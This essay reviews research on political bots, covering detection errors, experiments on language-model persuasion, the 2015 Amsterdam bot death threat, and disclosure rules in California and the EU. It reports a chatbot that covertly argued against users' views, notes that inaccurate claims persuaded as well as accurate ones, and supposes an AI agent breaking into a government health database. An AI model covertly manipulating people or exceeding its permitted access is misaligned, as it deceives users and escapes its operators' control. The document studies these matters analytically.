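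Monaco and Woolley conclude from the two cases that whether bots are good or bad for society "depends on how they are designed and used". This is the right reply to people who think all political bots are sinister. Woolley's 2020 review gives more examples of useful political bots, including PolitiBot, which sent news to Telegram users during the 2016 Spanish election and satisfied more than 70% of them.

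But the conclusion isn't specific to bots, since it also applies to telephones, and it leaves out the platform's role. The program that flooded #RompeElMiedo needed to do little more than post text with a hashtag, and activists could have used it to repost the map, so the harm came from its use rather than its design. If Gallagher was right about the spam filter, the result for #SobrinaEPN also depended on one of Twitter's rules, which neither the bot's designer nor its user controlled. Twitter could have reduced the damage by changing that rule.

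People can also disagree about which uses are good. Some bots watch for Wikipedia edits from politicians' offices and announce them on Twitter. Voters may welcome the scrutiny, but Woolley notes that it may also discourage officials from using Wikipedia at all. Biden's chatbot was an ordinary campaign tool, but his opponents had no reason to welcome it because it helped his party find its voters.

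The chatbot's honesty is a better reason to approve of it than the cause it supports, but disclosing that it is a bot may matter less than disclosing its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect, while a bot label alone did little. A campaign's own chatbot makes its purpose fairly obvious, whereas covert accounts hide both their purpose and the fact that they are bots.

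### Has research exaggerated the problem?

The main objection to research on political bots is that researchers have overcounted them and assumed that those they counted were influential. Darius Kazemi, a programmer and artist who makes bots, argues in Brookings' *Darius Kazemi on the great bot panic* that much of the research and reporting on bots causes unnecessary concern. He also objects to people using "bot" as shorthand for fake news.

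The counting problem comes from how detection works. Researchers usually train a program on accounts already labelled as human or automated. The program learns which features go with each label, such as posting patterns, connections and language, and then classifies new accounts. Even a good detector can produce a bad count when bots are rare. Suppose that 5,000 out of 100,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector classifies 95% of bots and 95% of humans correctly. It will flag 4,750 bots and 4,750 people, so half the flagged accounts are human and the apparent share of bots is 9.5% instead of 5%.

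Woolley's review cites a well-known estimate by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara that 400,000 bots took part in the Twitter discussion of the 2016 American election and wrote about a fifth of the posts. The estimate depends on the bot detector used. Even if it is correct, the bots may have had less than a fifth of the influence, since many of their posts may have had almost no readers.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) defend the field in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, but concede that bot detection is far from solved. Some of them helped build the detectors under attack, so they have a stake in the dispute. Detection is difficult partly because a single operator usually creates bots in groups, and the bots in a group resemble each other. A detector can learn the quirks of one group, score almost perfectly on test data from that group, and then miss the next group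 entirely. Detectors can therefore undercount bots as well as overcount them.

Cresci and colleagues disagree with critics who go further, such as Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, who called the field "fundamentally flawed". They reply that Gallwitz and Kreil investigated only one detector, partly on a small set of public figures' accounts, which social media teams often run. Gallwitz and Kreil also labelled automated news-headline accounts as human. Those accounts are bots under Monaco and Woolley's definition, so some of the detector's supposed errors were disagreements about what counts as a bot.

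The two sides disagree less about bots' influence than they seem to. Cresci and colleagues find no scientific consensus on how well bots influence people, because most researchers have studied how to detect bots and few have measured their effects. Some studies find that bots play a prominent part in spreading dubious content, and others find the opposite. Woolley had written in 2020 that evidence of large-scale offline effects "remains slim".

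None of this shows that bots are harmless. Cresci and colleagues note that platforms have removed some accounts that researchers had identified as malicious. They also cite a 2014 alert, issued after earlier research on bots, in which the American financial regulator warned about stock manipulation on social media. Finding even some malicious bots is useful, but these are selected successes and we can infer little from them about the average bot.

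The objection is strong against headline counts and claims that bots swung an election, but weaker against the Mexican case. A detector would help establish who was responsible, but people who opened #RompeElMiedo that evening could see without one that it was full of junk. The junk got in their way whether programs or paid workers had posted it.

### New evidence on persuasion

When Monaco and Woolley were writing, few political bots could sustain an argument. Language models can, and researchers have since tested how well they change people's minds. These experiments involve conversation, whereas most of the tactics in chapter 3 work by volume. Hashtag spam and denial-of-service attacks don't have to convince anyone. The new evidence therefore applies mainly to successors to Biden's chatbot.

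The largest comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated the policy again. The researchers compared the results with those from non-political chats.

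| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

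The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, which is worrying if a campaign doesn't care whether its chatbot is accurate.

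In a separate experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. A shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close contest, but only if a campaign could get many voters to sit through a conversation like this, which the participants were paid to do.

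*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which models from four leading companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Outside a paid survey, a bot has to get people talking about its subject before it can persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard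 deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. An AI can therefore be very persuasive and still have little influence. The study covers only one policy, and a covert chatbot might have more influence on a subject that its users raise every day. Still, of these studies, it comes closest to testing whether a chatbot can covertly persuade people, as many fear, and the effect was small.

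In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise sees no evidence that the abilities measured in studies have carried over to real politics. This lack of evidence is more informative about open campaigns, which have reason to advertise their successes, than about covert ones. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A crowd of fake supporters is manipulation in this sense because it misleads people about what others think, an effect that studies of one-to-one conversations about policy don't measure.

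CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Texting lets a campaign start the conversation and reach people who would never open its chatbot, but the voter still has to reply.

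## Who answers for a bot: the Amsterdam death threat and disclosure rules

### The Amsterdam death threat

The operators of covert political bots are hard to find. In an Amsterdam case, the police easily found a bot's owner, but it was still unclear who was to blame.

On 11 February 2015 Jeffry van der Goot, a game developer, announced on Twitter that the police had just visited about a death threat. It came from a bot that tried to combine "random chunks" of van der Goot's old tweets into new sentences that made sense. Motherboard gives the threat as "I seriously want to kill people", which is probably a translation, since the original was apparently in Dutch. Van der Goot said the tweet also mentioned an event in Amsterdam, which helps to explain why a detective who found it online took it seriously. The tweet was a reply to another bot, though not a threat against that bot, and van der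 Goot said this made it even harder to explain.

Accounts differ on who made the bot. Chang says that van der Goot wrote it, and Woolley's doctoral dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus* (2018), says much the same. News reports from February 2015 contradict them. Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police* says that van der Goot owned the bot but did not create it. The Daily Dot identifies the creator as a French student who went by Wxcafé, and Motherboard adds that Wxcafé built it for van der Goot. *Botifesto* (2016), an essay by Woolley, boyd and colleagues also known as "How to Think About Bots", correctly distinguishes the owner from the programmer.

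According to van der Goot, the police wanted only an explanation and the deletion of the account, and van der Goot agreed to both. Popular Science's *Amsterdam Police Respond To Death Threat Created By A Twitter Bot* reports that the police held van der Goot responsible because the bot posted under its owner's name and used its owner's words. All of this comes from van der Goot's tweets, and Splinter said it might be a hoax. Wxcafé tweeted about being "kinda scared" and not knowing who, if anyone, was legally responsible.

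### Three theories of what caused the threat

Chang reports that Monaco and Woolley use the case in discussing bots and AI, and approach accountability through three theories of how people and technology act together. He calls their treatment a primer. This section's applications of the theories to the Amsterdam tweet are not from the book.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, set out the theory of situated action in 1987. She argued that people do not follow plans the way a computer runs a program. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water has to respond to the current. *SITUATED ACTION MODELS* (2010), which reproduces Bonnie Nardi's summary, explains that the theory traces activity to the details of a particular situation and gives less weight to the formal properties of tools or to people's lasting values. On this view,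 the threat arose because several things coincided. The program picked certain old phrases, another bot's post gave it something to reply to, an event was coming up in Amsterdam, and a detective was reading. Without the event, the same sentence might have passed as a bad joke. But Suchman's theory is about human activity, so it explains how the sentence came to look like a threat better than it explains how the program assembled it.

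Activity theory, which Nardi helped to bring into the study of computers, comes from Soviet psychology. It starts with what a person is trying to achieve and treats tools as means to that end. Nardi criticised situated action for neglecting people's purposes. She imagined a birdwatcher, an entomologist and a meteorologist on the same nature walk, who would notice different things because they had come for different reasons. The bot was presumably meant to amuse people with sentences that sounded like van der Goot. Neither van der Goot nor Wxcafé was trying to threaten anyone, and the program had no purposes. The threat was therefore an accident in a human project, and it happened because nobody had equipped the bot to reject such a sentence.

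The French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop actor-network theory, which treats anything that affects what happens as an actor, whether or not it has intentions. He rejected both the claim that guns kill people and the claim that people do, because a person holding a gun can do things that neither could do alone. On this view, a whole network would have caused the threat, including Wxcafé's code, van der Goot's tweets, Twitter's reply function and the other bot. The theory is a useful check against blaming a single culprit. It is less useful to the police, because the network that led to their visit also includes the detective's search, and nobody would blame the detective for the threat.

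Activity theory is the easiest of these to connect with responsibility, since it keeps people separate from their tools. But all of them explain how something happened, and establishing who was at fault also requires a view about what each person should have done.

### Extensions of their makers

Monaco and Woolley hold that bots act as extensions of their creators' will and desires, even though the people and programs they meet online can produce results their creators did not intend, as with @everyword. Woolley's dissertation calls the bot a "proxy" for its builder, meaning a substitute that is connected to the builder but functions separately. He writes that the builder is responsible "to a degree" for what the bot does.

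The idea came from Woolley's interviews with people who made bots. One American developer, whose account posted almost every second, wrote to Woolley to object to being called a bot, explaining that he was a human whose software posted for him. "Extension" describes this case well because the developer saw the account as expressing his views and wanted it to keep posting while he was away, even though he did not write each message when it went out.

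The Amsterdam case fits less well because the bot was an extension of two people, using van der Goot's words and Wxcafé's code. If the police relied on the claim that there is always a human designer behind a bot, they would look for Wxcafé in France, although van der Goot, who had the most direct control over the account, was in Amsterdam.

The bot did what it was built to do, which was to make new sentences from old ones. The other bot may have prompted the reply, but the words came from van der Goot's old tweets and the program's random choices. So Woolley's explanation of the surprise, that the bot went beyond the tasks its builder believed he had programmed, doesn't quite fit either. Wxcafé could not have predicted the exact sentence, but anyone who builds a program to recombine a person's tweets can predict that some results will be unpleasant.

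This matters because legal responsibility often depends on what people should have foreseen. David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer, told Motherboard in an interview about the case that some offences require an intention to commit the crime, while for others recklessness may be enough. A court might therefore want to know whether the programmer had taken precautions. Darius Kazemi, the botmaker who thinks researchers exaggerate the danger of bots, told Motherboard that he keeps a list of hateful terms his bots never use. Van der Goot thought such a list would be useless. Both have a point. A ban on the word "kill" would have stopped this tweet, but it would miss threats in other words and, if it covered every form of the word, would also block "this heat is killing me". A filter would still be an easy way for a builder to show some effort to prevent threats.

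Kazemi also said of running a bot that "it's almost like you're signing up for a customer service job". This suggests a continuing duty, which falls more naturally on the owner than on the programmer. It also helps explain why the police could ask van der Goot to delete the account without finding that he had meant the threat or been careless, since an owner can have a duty to stop a bot without deserving punishment for what it has already said.

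Woolley, boyd and colleagues discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot built by a Swiss art group that wanted to be surprised by what it bought. Each week it spent $100 in bitcoin on random purchases from an illegal online market. It bought the drug MDMA, and the police seized the pills and the laptop. The artists said they took responsibility for what the bot did, but the prosecutor dropped the charges because of the public interest in the questions the work raised. The artists were answerable for the purchase even though they escaped punishment. Saying that the particular item surprised them would have been a poor excuse, since they had chosen both the market and the random selection.

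The terms "extension" and "proxy" do not settle how much responsibility a builder has, because "to a degree" leaves the degree open. *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (Woolley and Howard, 2016) argues that blame used to be fairly easy to place, and that researchers should be open to locating agency in code as well as in people. That may help a researcher explain an outcome, but code cannot be fined. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* avoided the difficulty by asking who ran the website and whether the company had taken reasonable care.

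More capable software makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a language model that can use software and websites by itself. The agent breaks into a government health database, and the government learns of this only months later. If we call the agent an extension of the company and the breach unintended, we still don't know who should have prevented it or who should have reported it sooner.

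### The case against a general ban

Woolley, boyd, Parrish and ten others wrote *Botifesto* after a workshop at Data & Society. They oppose policies that blacklist all bots, because these would also remove social media accounts that report earthquakes, help journalists or make people laugh. They also point out that platforms such as Twitter and Facebook can't catch every bot and don't want to.

Instead, they suggest limiting specific behaviours to protect two values, decisional privacy and democratic discourse. Decisional privacy means making one's own choices without unwanted interference, so a bot should not unduly influence how people vote or what medical treatment they receive. Democratic discourse needs a variety of voices, so regulators should ask whether a bot helps people to be heard or drowns them out.

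The second value is the more useful of the two because it gives a clear way to judge hashtag flooding. Decisional privacy depends on what "unduly" means, since every campaign leaflet tries to influence votes. The essay raises this problem with the example of bots that nudge people towards healthier habits, interference that many people would welcome.

Monaco and Woolley promise recommendations for researchers, policymakers and technologists. Their closing advice about bots, which Chang quotes, is to "instill our best qualities into them and keep our worst qualities out". This follows from their view that bots reflect the people who build and use them. It is reasonable advice for a well-meaning programmer but of little use to a legislator, because somebody hired to smear a candidate is not trying to put good qualities into a bot. Chang's review mentions no specific legal proposal from the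 book.

### Disclosure in California and the European Union

A disclosure rule requires a bot to reveal that it is not a person. It suits the essay's approach because it restricts one kind of behaviour and leaves alone bots that don't deceive people. In September 2018, the governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018). *I Am Robot* (2019), a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes it as the first American law of its kind.

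California's statute defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. This is much narrower than Monaco and Woolley's definition. It leaves out programs without accounts, and probably also cyborg accounts on which a person still writes many of the posts. The statute's central rule, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies to anyone, including companies and government agencies, who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California.

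A person who uses an undisclosed bot breaks the law only if they intend to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. The deception must also aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. A bot that poses as a local resident and gives the correct date of an election might therefore be lawful, because it deceives people about who is speaking but not about the content of the message. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the section.

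Schwartz (2019) notes that these limits leave public-service bots largely unaffected. They also exclude a good deal of political manipulation, such as harassing a journalist or disrupting a protest when no election is involved. The law places no duty on platforms or hosting companies. Assembly Member Wilson introduced *Assembly Bill No. 410* (California Legislature, 2025) to amend the law, but a committee held the bill back in August 2025.

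Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act bases its disclosure rule on the technology used, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name.

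| | California, section 17941 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The person or organisation using the bot | The provider of the AI system |
| Intent required | To mislead about the bot's identity in order to deceive about content | None |
| Purpose covered | A sale or a vote in an election | Any direct interaction with people |
| Main exceptions | None needed once the user discloses the bot | Cases where the AI is obvious, and some law enforcement systems |
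| In application since | 1 July 2019 | 2 August 2026 |

The article also requires deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule also applies from 2 August 2026. Separately, providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, with extra time for systems already on the market.

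### What disclosure would have changed

Neither law existed in 2015, but the Amsterdam bot is a good test of both. California's law would not have applied to it, even if everyone involved had lived there, because van der Goot was not trying to mislead anyone, sell anything or influence a vote.

The European rule might not have applied either. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that shuffles old phrases may fall outside the Act, as ELIZA probably would. Monaco and Woolley define a bot in terms close to that exclusion, as a program that carries out instructions a human ultimately defined, so some of the book's bots are not AI systems under European law. If the Amsterdam bot did count as one, the duty to build in a disclosure would probably have fallen on Wxcafé.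 The California law instead holds the user responsible, as the Dutch police did.

Labeling the account as a bot might have helped the detective, since van der Goot had to explain to the police what a Twitter bot was. But it would not have changed the tweet, and the police would still have had reason to check, because anyone can call an account a bot and then type threats by hand. Popular Science raised a similar concern, that people who post real threats could claim a robot had done it.

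A covert account that uses a language model to pose as a voter and spread lies about a candidate is close to the case California's legislators had in mind, and its operator could comply by labelling the account. Article 50 would probably also require disclosure, without proof that the operator meant to deceive. It would go further with an honest campaign bot too. Biden's chatbot would reveal that it was not human if asked, whereas Article 50 requires that people be told from the start, unless it is obvious.

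The covert account's operator won't comply with a disclosure rule, because disclosure would reveal that the account is a bot. The rule doesn't help investigators identify the operator, who may be abroad and may have registered the account under an invented name. If they do identify the operator, they could act on the concealment under Article 50 without proving that the posts were false.

Disclosure would have helped the protesters who used #RompeElMiedo even less. The march was neither a sale nor an election, and simple programs that paste junk into a hashtag may not be AI systems under the European definition. Even if every bot account had carried a label, the posts would still have buried the map. Labels could have helped only if Twitter had let people hide all labelled bots at once.

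### Platforms' own rules

Platforms can act without knowing who runs an account. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of eight platforms and found large differences. LinkedIn prohibited bots, X (formerly Twitter) allowed them if they used its official interface, and Mastodon required them to identify themselves and name their owner.

The researchers then tested enforcement with a bot that logged in through an ordinary web browser and posted AI-generated material. They report that none of the eight platforms detected and stopped it. The test was easy for the bot, however, because the researchers created the accounts by hand and avoided spam, misleading posts and contact with other users. It shows that a single quiet bot can get through, but it is weak evidence of how platforms would respond to thousands of accounts flooding a hashtag. Radivojevic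 and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which Twitter had suspended only 153 of the 849 bots that researchers had detected in year-old data. Detectors make errors, so some of the 849 may have been people, but probably not most of them.

Woolley's interviews suggest that a platform's design can limit bots even when its enforcement is patchy. One builder told him in 2016 that she could run several thousand accounts on Twitter but was lucky to keep fifteen going on Facebook, where programmers had less access and the software kept changing. She and another builder said that when Facebook caught their fake automated profiles, it encouraged them to turn the profiles into pages, where it allowed more automation. Woolley thought bots could probably spread misinformation most effectively on pages, because people talk to strangers there.
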